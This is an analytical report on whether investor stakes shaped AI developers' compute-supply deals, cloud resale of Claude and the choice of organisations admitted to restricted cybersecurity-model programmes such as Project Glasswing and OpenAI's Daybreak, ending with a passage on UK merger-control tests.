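The table lists the main deals in which a developer bought computing or a supplier invested. The investment and contract details for November 2025 and April 2026 come partly from AllMind's chronology. "None known" means that neither company is known to own shares in the other.

| Date | Developer and partner | Investment | Supply contract | Which came first |
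|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Microsoft's first investment | Exclusive use of Azure | Together |
| 2023 | Anthropic, Google | $550 million, then up to $2 billion more | Google Cloud contract | Same year |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Amazon | First convertible notes | AWS contract | Together |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Amazon | $4 billion more | AWS becomes primary training partner | Together |
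| January 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft | None new | First refusal replaces exclusivity | No new purchase |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, CoreWeave | OpenAI receives CoreWeave stock | Cloud contract | Together |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, AMD | OpenAI receives AMD warrant | Processor order | Together |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, Google | None new | Up to a million TPUs | Stake |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Existing stake reset at 27% | $250 billion more of Azure; first refusal ends | Stake |
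| November 2025 | OpenAI, Amazon | None yet | $38 billion of AWS | Contract |
| 18 November 2025 | Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia | Both promise to invest | $30 billion of Azure | Together |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Amazon | $50 billion, mostly conditional | $100 billion more of AWS | Together |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Nvidia | $30 billion | Years of earlier processor purchases | Purchases |
| March and April 2026 | Anthropic, Google | $10 billion, March | More TPUs, with Broadcom, 6 April | Stake |
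| 20 April 2026 | Anthropic, Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion later | Up to five gigawatts | Together |
| By May 2026 | Anthropic, SpaceX | None known | Colossus capacity | No known stake |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Akamai | None known | About $11.6 billion over seven years | No known stake |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Nscale | None known | Data-centre capacity | No known stake |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, AMD | Up to $5 billion | Up to two gigawatts | Together |
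| November 2026 | Anthropic, Broadcom | $1 billion | TPU supply agreed in April | Contract |

In nine of the nineteen deals that involved a purchase, the companies announced an investment at the same time, so the dates cannot show whether the investment led to the purchase or the purchase led to the investment. The other ten deals are more useful for answering that question.

### Did the stake lead to the purchase?

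If ownership determined where developers bought, they would buy mostly from suppliers that already held shares in them. Their purchases in the early years fit this pattern fairly well. OpenAI used Microsoft because its contract required it to, and Anthropic placed its first very large orders with Google and Amazon.

Since late 2025, AI developers' choice of suppliers has followed ownership much less closely. OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon three months before Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI. SpaceX, which has no known stake in Anthropic, appears to have received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The size of a stake also doesn't reliably predict the size of a contract. Amazon owns slightly more of Anthropic than Google does, and Anthropic calls AWS its primary provider, yet Anthropic has promised Google a larger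 minimum spend over a shorter period.

SpaceX, Akamai and Nscale are good counterexamples only if they own no part of Anthropic. None of them is among the seven buyers Lichtenberg lists for the November private placement. They could still have small holdings, because the prospectus section on principal shareholders leaves out nonvoting shares. The prospectus does not mention Akamai's contract with Anthropic by name; Cape Fear Advisors found it in Akamai's own filings.

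A supplier might also have given Anthropic a claim on its shares. Cape Fear Advisors found a warrant, valued at $1.128 billion, from a company that leases to Anthropic, but the filing withholds the company's name. If the company is Nscale, for example, Nscale's deal would no longer be evidence that Anthropic buys from companies with which it has no equity tie. SpaceX would still be the strongest counterexample, since it competes with Anthropic and has no obvious reason to do it a favour.

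The second explanation, that purchases lead to stakes, fits the newer investors best. Broadcom was supplying TPUs before it bought shares, and Nvidia had sold processors to OpenAI for years before investing. AMD promised to invest in Anthropic in the same agreement that covered its chips. A supplier that is about to build a factory line or data centre for one customer has good reason to want part of that customer's success, and owning shares may also help it win the next order. OpenAI's warrant from AMD explicitly links shares to purchases, although in that case the customer earns shares in AMD by buying.

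A shortage of computing capacity could explain both the purchases and the stakes. Anthropic "scrambled" for capacity in 2026 after unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A company in that position buys from whoever can deliver, including a rival such as SpaceX, and may pay a premium for short-term capacity, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* that even Microsoft, which fully owns both Azure and the code-hosting service GitHub, had to buy extra capacity for GitHub from its competitor AWS in June.

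The chip shortage probably explains why Anthropic signed with so many suppliers so quickly. Several of those suppliers also wanted to invest because the orders were so large. The shortage does not explain their interest in shares, since Broadcom could sell scarce chips without buying any part of Anthropic. Nor did Anthropic urgently need the suppliers' money by November, when it held more than $100 billion.

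The early stakes still matter because they influenced which chips Anthropic learned to use. A supplier that invested in 2023 had done years of joint engineering with Anthropic by the time the shortage came, and a new supplier had to offer something Anthropic could use quickly. SpaceX could do that because its data centres use Nvidia processors, which Anthropic already knew how to use.

Ownership may also affect the terms of a contract more than the choice of supplier. Anthropic can leave SpaceX at fairly short notice, but its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft bind it for years. The three clouds may have used their position as investors to get firmer commitments. Another possible explanation is that SpaceX, which trains its own models, wants to be able to take its capacity back. To settle the question, outsiders would need to see the offers that Anthropic rejected. If it turned down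 a cheaper and equally good bid from a company that owned no shares in Anthropic, that would be strong evidence that ownership had swayed the decision.

### What happens when a customer buys Claude through a cloud

A business can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through a cloud marketplace such as Amazon's Bedrock. For marketplace purchases, the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The customer avoids setting up a new supplier and can often count the purchase toward the minimum it has already promised to spend with that cloud. Anthropic gets access to the cloud provider's sales force and customers, and says any one organisation would find that access hard to match directly.

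Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google together kept about $351 million, or roughly 16%, of the $2.16 billion of Claude they sold in 2025, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Anthropic records the full sale price as revenue and their share as a selling cost, reasoning that it sets the price and provides the service.

OpenAI has told investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The effect was smaller in 2025, when subtracting the fees would have reduced revenue from about $4.6 billion to $4.2 billion. The complaint is more plausible for 2026 because the fees have grown so much. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* makes the more modest point that Anthropic's revenue is not directly comparable with that of most listed software companies.

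The press has reported several percentages for marketplace sales, and they measure different things. The dollar amounts below combine those percentages with the yearly and half-yearly revenue in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and the third-quarter figure Rijo reported later.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Sold through marketplaces | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
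| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $4.5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | About 40% | $6.8 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.3 billion | 44% | $14.6 billion |

The 48% covers the first half of 2026 and the 44% covers the first nine months, which implies that the share fell to about 40% in the third quarter (between 39% and 42%, allowing for rounding). *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives 48% for January to September, but it was published before Anthropic's third-quarter results, so this is almost certainly the half-year figure mislabelled. The 2025 percentage covers only Amazon and Google, while the 2026 percentages also include Microsoft.

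The clouds' fees are less clear. Anthropic's payments to its channel partners, which include the three clouds, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase alone equals about 35% of marketplace sales in those six months, more than twice the average fee in 2025. Either the clouds' cut has risen steeply or the total includes payments for something other than marketplace sales. The published percentages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the answer matters a great deal to Anthropic's profits.

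The cloud provider bills marketplace customers, so it knows who they are, how much they spend and on what terms. It also holds Anthropic's cash for a time. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warns that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer.

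A stake in Anthropic gives a reseller some reason to promote Claude over its own model. At the 2025 rate, Amazon would keep about $16 from a $100 sale of Claude, plus whatever it earned from supplying the computing. On a $100 sale of its own Nova model, it would keep the full amount but bear all the costs. At the listing price, however, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about 16 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. If investors valued a new customer's spending at the same multiple, $100 a year of lasting Claude sales would add nearly $240 to the value of Amazon's stake.

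That gain exists only on paper, and the manager in charge of selling Nova may not care about it. Microsoft's behaviour suggests that even a large stake does not determine which supplier an investor chooses. Microsoft owned perhaps a quarter of OpenAI, but *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it began using its own MAI models in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features.

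A cloud provider can also sell a developer's models without owning a stake in the developer. Google sells OpenAI's models and has no known shareholding in the company. Ownership mattered more when Microsoft's exclusive rights kept those models off rival clouds. OpenAI and Google both lost sales to customers who wanted to buy the models through Google's marketplace.

### Many suppliers, most of them shareholders

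Park, writing for the news site Forkast, argues that Anthropic's range of chips and suppliers frees it from the bottlenecks that hold back developers tied to one cloud. Much of this argument is sound. If Amazon finishes a data centre late, Anthropic can run more of Claude on TPUs or Nvidia processors, and each supplier knows that Anthropic could place its next large order elsewhere.

The threat works mainly for new orders, though. Anthropic cannot move the spending it has already promised to Google, Amazon and Microsoft without paying for capacity it does not use. Its bargaining power therefore depends on continuing to grow and need more capacity.

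Suppliers that all own part of Anthropic still seem to have reason to compete hard for its business. Suppose Google offered to do $1 billion of the work Amazon does for Anthropic for 20% less. If Anthropic accepted, Amazon would lose about $390 million of operating profit at AWS's average margin, while its 14.6% stake would give it only about $29 million of Anthropic's $200 million saving. Amazon would therefore still have a strong incentive to match Google's price.

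Shared ownership matters more where the suppliers' interests align. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all hold shares that would probably lose value if Anthropic chose to grow more slowly, and most of them would also lose future sales. Anthropic can use competition between suppliers to negotiate prices, but that competition would help it little if it wanted to buy less computing overall.

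A developer that buys from several chip suppliers can still depend on one manufacturer. Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all use TSMC to manufacture their AI processors, so a long interruption there would affect every kind of chip that Anthropic uses to run Claude. TSMC is now a shareholder too, but its $0.5 billion stake adds very little to its existing influence as the manufacturer.

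## Who gets access to restricted models

A developer that restricts access to a model can favour its shareholders, whereas one that sells a model openly has little chance to do so, because every customer can buy it on the same day. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a limited group of organisations, several of which owned part of the company.

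### How Anthropic chose, from April to October

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break into computers. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wanted defenders to repair important software before other developers built equally capable models. On 7 April it launched the project with eleven outside partners: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Amazon (through AWS), the chip firms Nvidia and Broadcom, the security software firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name.

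Anthropic chose the participants. Fortune (2026) described the project as invitation-only, although maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme. The stated criteria were broad. The partners would work on their "foundational systems", which Anthropic said made up a very large part of what attackers could target, and the other organisations built or maintained critical software. Anthropic did not publish a minimum size or an explanation of how it had compared candidates.

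Anthropic promised up to $100 million of usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first 50 or so organisations shared them equally. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) At those prices, the model could read 80 billion tokens for $2 million. In return, partners were to use the model for defence and share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

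By the start of June, these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer criterion than the launch announcement did: a successful attack on any newcomer's code could be catastrophic. For most of the newcomers, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Newcomers also had to meet security requirements before using the model.

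Anthropic said discussions with governments and the software industry informed this expansion, which followed several weeks of work with its existing Glasswing partners. Those partners included Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest shareholders, so the two companies may have had some influence over who joined next. Anthropic does not say whether any partner proposed or opposed a candidate.

The US government soon took a more direct role in deciding who got access. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model for the general public that blocks some high-risk requests, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to Glasswing participants, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports. The government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. Late in the month it let the company restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of government-approved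 organisations, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). During those weeks, a shareholder that wanted Mythos 5 needed approval from both Anthropic and the government.

On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications for three tiers of access. The table is based on a later edition of the *Cyber Verification Program* document, which covers the Mythos models and recent Opus and Sonnet models.

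| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

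Outsiders can check these criteria much more easily than the April criteria. A security-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if, for example, it is a full member of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams or has an accreditation from a recognised testing body. A shareholding would not help it meet either criterion. Specialized Access leaves more room for judgement, because Anthropic and the US government review each applicant in depth.

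According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the Glasswing members that Anthropic chose in the spring move into Specialized Access and need no fresh approval for current models. If a shareholding helped any company get chosen, that company therefore kept the benefit under the new system. A power company that applies now does not qualify for that tier just by running critical infrastructure. It must show that it is authorised to test such systems and that Red Team Access does not cover the work.

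### The launch partners' ties to Anthropic

The table shows the eleven partners' ties on 7 April 2026, before the funding rounds and supply deals of later months. As in the earlier table of ties, a circle marks an indirect tie and a blank means no tie has been confirmed.

| Launch partner | Shareholder | Supplier | Reseller | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Google | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
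| Microsoft | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Nvidia | ✓ | ○ | | |
| Cisco | ✓ | | | |
| JPMorganChase | ✓ | | | |
| Broadcom | | ✓ | | |
| Apple | | | | |
| CrowdStrike | | | | |
| Linux Foundation | | | | |
| Palo Alto Networks | | | | |

Six of the eleven owned shares in Anthropic. Amazon and Google had been investors since 2023. Microsoft and Nvidia invested part of the money they had promised in the $30 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February. Nvidia had therefore already invested before it bought shares at the November listing, so the lowest estimates of its stake are unlikely to be correct.

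KSL's factbox of Anthropic's main backers omits Cisco and JPMorganChase, though both have invested. Cisco's investment arm joined the March 2025 round, in which all the investors together bought about 5.7% of the company, based on figures in Anthropic (2025). Cisco's share must have been smaller, and later rounds would have diluted it. JPMorganChase joined the February 2026 round, less than eight weeks before Glasswing began. It invested through two units, one of them called the Security and Resiliency Initiative. A bank's funds can hold shares for clients, so the stake may matter less to the bank itself than the tick suggests.

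Broadcom had no known shares in Anthropic until November, but its financial tie in April was probably much larger than Cisco's. Rijo found in the contracts attached to the prospectus that Broadcom's agreement to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for chip rent took effect on 31 March. Broadcom appeared on the launch list a week later, on 7 April, the day after Anthropic announced new chip capacity from Google and Broadcom.

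For the other four, funding announcements show no stake. But these announcements list only "significant investors", so Apple, CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks could have held a few shares without being listed. The customer column is even less complete. Anthropic said in February that eight of the Fortune 10, the ten largest US companies by revenue, were paying for Claude, so Apple may well have been a customer. Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two security efforts through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects.

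### Ownership or widely used software

Every supplier known to own part of Anthropic on 7 April was a launch partner, and so was the chip firm that had just agreed to lend Anthropic billions. Someone who suspects favouritism can cite these ties as well as the count of six.

The rival explanation is that the same companies run the software everybody else depends on. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the main operating systems and browsers, and a large part of the world's websites and business systems run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic had ignored its shareholders and chosen the companies whose software flaws would hurt the most people, it would have picked most of the same ones.

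The two explanations cannot be separated for the large clouds. The three biggest all owned part of Anthropic, so there is no equally important cloud without a stake to compare them with. Other industries allow better comparisons. The table compares partners with similar firms that Anthropic did not name at launch.

| Industry | Named at launch | Comparable firms not named |
|---|---|---|
| Security software | CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, no known stake | Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable, no known stake |
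| Banking | JPMorganChase, shareholder | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, shareholders through their funds; Bank of America and Citi, no known stake |
| Business software | Microsoft, shareholder | Salesforce, shareholder; Oracle, no known stake |
| Chips | Nvidia, shareholder; Broadcom, supplier and lender | AMD and Intel, no known stake |

The seven security companies are those whose share prices fell when news of Mythos leaked in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). None has a known stake in Anthropic, so ownership cannot explain why Anthropic named only two of them. Size could, since those two, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are the largest of the seven.

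Investing in Anthropic was not enough to make a bank a launch partner. Funds belonging to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley invested in the same round as JPMorganChase, but of the three banks, only JPMorganChase was a launch partner. It is the largest bank in the United States, which again fits the explanation that Anthropic chose partners for their importance. Salesforce is a better counterexample to the idea that a stake secures access. Its venture arm had backed Anthropic since 2023, and a very large number of companies keep their customer records in its software, but Anthropic did not name it as a launch partner.

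The chip firms fit the ownership explanation best. Intel and AMD make the main processors in most personal computers and servers, so a serious flaw in their products would affect a great many people. Neither had a known stake in Anthropic or a known contract to supply it in April, and neither was a launch partner. Nvidia and Broadcom both had close ties to Anthropic, and both were launch partners. But there were also other reasons to include them. Broadcom owns VMware, whose software many companies use to run their servers, and Nvidia's software runs in most of the data centres that train AI models.

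Intel, Salesforce or any of the other companies that Anthropic didn't name could still have had access to the model, because Anthropic gave it to 40 or more organisations without naming them.

OpenAI was choosing participants for a similar programme in the same month, so its choices offer another comparison. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) names 17 companies that had signed up by 16 April. Five were also on Anthropic's list: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Cisco and JPMorganChase have no known shares in OpenAI, though a bank as large as JPMorganChase may have lending or other ties to it. OpenAI evidently wanted these two for some reason other than shareholding, and Anthropic may have wanted them for the same reason.

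The other 12 companies can serve as a rough control group. Three of them (25%) held Anthropic shares through their funds (BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley), compared with 55% of Glasswing's launch partners. If stakes had no bearing on which of these 23 organisations Anthropic named, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. That probability drops to about 7% if Broadcom counts as an owner because of its loan.

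So with only eleven cases, reclassifying one company can change the result considerably. OpenAI's list is also a poor control group because it includes many banks and no cloud provider as large as Amazon's. A better sample might give a different answer. The sample needed is the list of organisations Anthropic considered, which nobody has published.

Later admissions offer some evidence against a strong ownership effect. Oxide Computer Company (2026), a small server maker with no known stake, announced in July that it had joined the programme. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access in June, according to the Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But shareholders lose very little when outsiders join a programme that already has 200 members, so favouritism would matter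 most in the first weeks.

Anthropic's familiarity with the chip firms and cloud providers may explain their early access better than either ownership or importance. Anthropic was preparing a secret model in a hurry and had to trust whoever received it. It already had contracts, confidentiality terms and engineers in daily contact with Google, Amazon and Broadcom. It also had its own reasons to want their systems repaired, because Claude runs in their data centres and a thief who broke into one might reach the model. A supplier could have got early access for these reasons even if nobody at Anthropic considered any stake it held in the company.

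Ownership was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a place among the eleven, and a firm's importance explains more of the list. It is quite possible that commercial ties also helped, especially for the chip firms. Memory-chip makers could provide a sharper test. Anthropic (2026) announced investments from Micron, Samsung and SK hynix on 28 May, and five days later it widened Glasswing to include more hardware companies. If all three joined then and similar firms without stakes did not, there would be a much stronger case that ownership mattered. Anthropic did not name the June entrants, so the timing alone does not show that it did.

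### What early access is worth

The most direct benefit of early access is time to repair flaws. Launch partners had the model for six months before the three-tier programme opened, and many had also used it for several weeks before the announcement. In June, Anthropic expected other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. A company that had already searched its own code would then have fewer flaws left for attackers to find.

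Much of the benefit of early access goes to people outside the partner organization. When Apple or a Linux Foundation project fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. That is a good argument for starting with companies whose software is widely used, even if they are shareholders in the AI developer. A bank that repairs its internal systems mainly protects itself and its customers, so early access gives it more of an advantage over other banks.

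Partners also gained advance knowledge of the model, which was valuable, judging by share prices. The March report that Mythos existed was enough to lower the share prices of the seven security companies by between 5% and 11%, before anyone outside the testing group could try the model. A security company with early access could see which of its products the model threatened and adjust its plans while competitors still had to guess.

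Amazon, Google and Microsoft had another use for the same knowledge because they build rival models. From weeks of testing, they would learn how far ahead Anthropic was and on which tasks. They would not learn how to build such a model, but the results could help them decide where to spend their research budgets.

The three clouds could also earn money from the project. Once the credits ran out, participants could buy Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's marketplace. Amazon and Google kept an average of 16% of their Claude sales in 2025. At that rate, a cloud would earn about $1.6 million in fees from a participant that spent $10 million through its marketplace. Anthropic would also pay the cloud for any computing it supplied to run the model.

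The October rules are less favourable to cloud providers. A customer that buys Mythos through a cloud provider gets it about five business days after approval. On Amazon's Bedrock marketplace, the programme is open only to customers with special data arrangements. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock does not yet support human review of requests flagged by automatic safety checks. Google's and Microsoft's customers do not face this restriction. Amazon, the cloud provider with the largest stake in Anthropic, therefore has the marketplace with the narrowest access, although its customers can also use a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS.

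This is one of the few cases where a safety rule visibly conflicts with an investor's sales, and Anthropic applied the rule. FTC staff found that at least one of the early cloud partnerships promised that the provider would get new models no later than the developer's own customers did. If Amazon has such a term, either the term exempts restricted models or Amazon has chosen not to insist on it.

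For security companies, the most valuable part of access may be the right to build the model into what they sell. Axios argues that access to models has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of competitive advantage in the industry. Membership covers a company's own systems, but Anthropic must separately approve each service for customers. In October Anthropic accepted applications only for services in which the security company's staff operate the model. It later began to accept some defensive products, provided that customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

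Early membership may also bring influence over the industry's rules. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It developed the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A company that helps write such a scale can make sure its own products score sensibly on it before companies outside the group can comment.

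### The firms left outside

Axios reports that organisations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted about 200, or roughly one in a thousand at most.

Small and medium-sized companies had the strongest grounds for complaint. Axios found that high prices and changing access rules made it nearly impossible for them to rely on the most advanced US models, even though they had much to fear from AI-assisted attacks. The experts it consulted also thought that a company could defend itself without those models. That weakens the claim that exclusion leaves a company helpless, but it is a weaker answer to a security vendor that loses a selling point because only its competitor has access.

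The public models were only a partial substitute. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders often found these models refused legitimate security work. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it launched Fable 5, whose safeguards it had deliberately made cautious.

Some of the angriest public criticism targeted the US government. After the June order, dozens of security leaders warned that it might weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

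These complaints concern scarcity, price, refusals and politics. No excluded company is known to have said publicly that it lost its place to a shareholder. This is only weak evidence that none lost its place this way, because a company that still hopes for access has good reason not to accuse the people who will review its application.

In June, Anthropic said it could not yet release such a model widely because that would require safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough not to block defenders. As far as it knew, no developer had built them. In October it gave its reasons for turning organisations away. It considers the nature of their work, whether it can verify their identity, the laws they operate under, whom they ultimately serve and the tier they want. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

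Ownership is not among these reasons, but the published rules do not require Anthropic's reviewers to ignore it, or require the company to disclose how many members are shareholders. An applicant that fails can try again after seven days, but Anthropic judges the new application too. The rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic launched Glasswing. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised simulated attacks.

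OpenAI aimed at more users than Anthropic from the start. In April, while Anthropic was admitting a few dozen organisations, OpenAI offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to customers who passed its highest level of verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) presents the two approaches as different responses to similar risks. OpenAI said it would rely on objective criteria and strong identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

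| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Programme | Project Glasswing, then the Cyber Verification Program | Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak |
| Tiers in November 2026 | Three | Two, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Individuals | Lowest tier | Blue, the lower tier |
| Credits for defenders | Up to $100 million | $10 million |
| US government's stated role in admission | Reviews top-tier applicants with Anthropic | None |
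| Use in products for customers | Separate approval for each one | Separate partner programme |

OpenAI's tiers differ greatly. In a test of advanced security requests, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol model responded to 1.5% of them, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in Red, to 95%, according to Axios. Blue still helps with ordinary defensive work, but for anything close to an attack it is hardly better than no access. Whoever decides on Red membership therefore largely controls who can use OpenAI's models for advanced security work.

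OpenAI itself decides who gets access to its restricted models. The factors it weighs include identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is far from objective and favours large security vendors over small ones. OpenAI also says that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access, but it makes no such statement about investors.

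The 17 participants OpenAI named in April do not look much like a list of its owners. Nvidia is the only one known to be both a supplier and a shareholder. Microsoft and Amazon, which own far more of OpenAI than any security vendor could, are absent. The list was partial, and Microsoft may not have needed to sign up because it already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Still, Microsoft and Amazon were the obvious companies to include if OpenAI had wanted to reward its shareholders publicly.

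In August OpenAI added a programme for companies that want to build its security models into their own products and services. It has 16 partners, including IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. OpenAI invites partners to "create differentiated offerings", meaning products that competitors without the same access cannot easily match.

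OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach as its models improved. When it prepared to release Astra in September, it limited the most advanced security features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile opened its programme to applicants. The two companies now run fairly similar systems. Both give wide access to moderately restricted tools and limit the strongest ones to a small group chosen largely at the developer's discretion.

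### Could an independent body do the choosing?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an "independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and governments might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects. This was vague enough that the body could coordinate repairs and set standards while Anthropic kept deciding who got the model. Six months later, Anthropic still controlled access itself, and the US government was involved only in the top tier.

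An independent body that decided who gets access would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, because its staff would have no reason to care whether an applicant supplied Anthropic with chips or owned 14% of it. It could also serve several developers, so that a hospital group or a small security firm would prove its identity once instead of applying separately to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic already accepts outside credentials as evidence for Red Team Access, including accreditations and memberships from other organisations. Letting one of those organisations verify applicants and publish the results would be a fairly small step. Specialized Access would be much harder to hand over to an outside organisation, because the reviewers need to know what the newest model can do, and Anthropic has good reason to tell very few people.

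Choosing the body's members would also be difficult. An industry association would probably depend on money and experts from large technology companies, which in this field means Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's shareholders could then be judging applications from their own competitors. The body would need its own funding, and a rule that members stand aside when the applicant is a company they own, supply or compete with.

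Governments own no shares in Anthropic, but the events of June show that they are not neutral either. The US government cut off access for defenders as well as possible attackers, and foreign applicants may doubt that it would treat them the same as American ones. Governments also run hacking operations, so they have an interest in who finds which flaws and when.

No outside body could take over every decision about access, because a developer has to be able to cut off a customer within minutes of seeing it misuse a model. It would also be unreasonable to hold Anthropic responsible for customers it had no power to refuse. A more workable division would let the outside body set the criteria, hear appeals and audit a sample of decisions, while the developer kept the power to suspend access in an emergency.

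Anthropic could take a simpler step now and publish, for each tier, how many applicants it accepts and rejects, how long they wait, and how many of those accepted and rejected are its shareholders, suppliers or resellers. Totals would not expose members who want to keep their names secret to avoid attracting attackers. Such figures for the 50 or so organisations admitted in April, and for those Anthropic turned down, would help readers judge favouritism far better than the eleven names it chose to announce.

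## How competition authorities have judged the partnerships

Competition authorities can obtain contracts and internal documents that outsiders never see. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used this power to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It allowed all three to continue without deciding whether any harmed competition.

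Under merger law, an authority can review a deal only if the deal counts as a merger. The authority must establish this before it can consider whether the deal harms competition. All three UK cases ended at that first step, each for a different reason.

### When a minority stake counts as a merger

UK law recognises three levels of control. An investor with *legal control* has a controlling interest, usually more than half the votes. An investor with *de facto control* can determine the company's policy without such a majority. An investor with *material influence*, the lowest level, can affect the company's policy but not determine it. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

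Reaching one of these levels is not unlawful in itself, but it allows the CMA to review the deal. The CMA can review it again if the investor later moves up a level, for example from material influence to de facto control, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. But an investor can greatly increase its influence without reaching the next level, and the CMA then has nothing new to review.

Besides votes, the CMA considers board seats, supply contracts and loans as sources of influence. A lender, for example, might threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company changes its plans. Weil, another law firm, describes the AI cases as an opportunity to consider how much influence contracts alone can give. In an earlier case, the CMA accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral, but said that a computing or distribution contract could give such influence if the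 developer came to depend on the other company.

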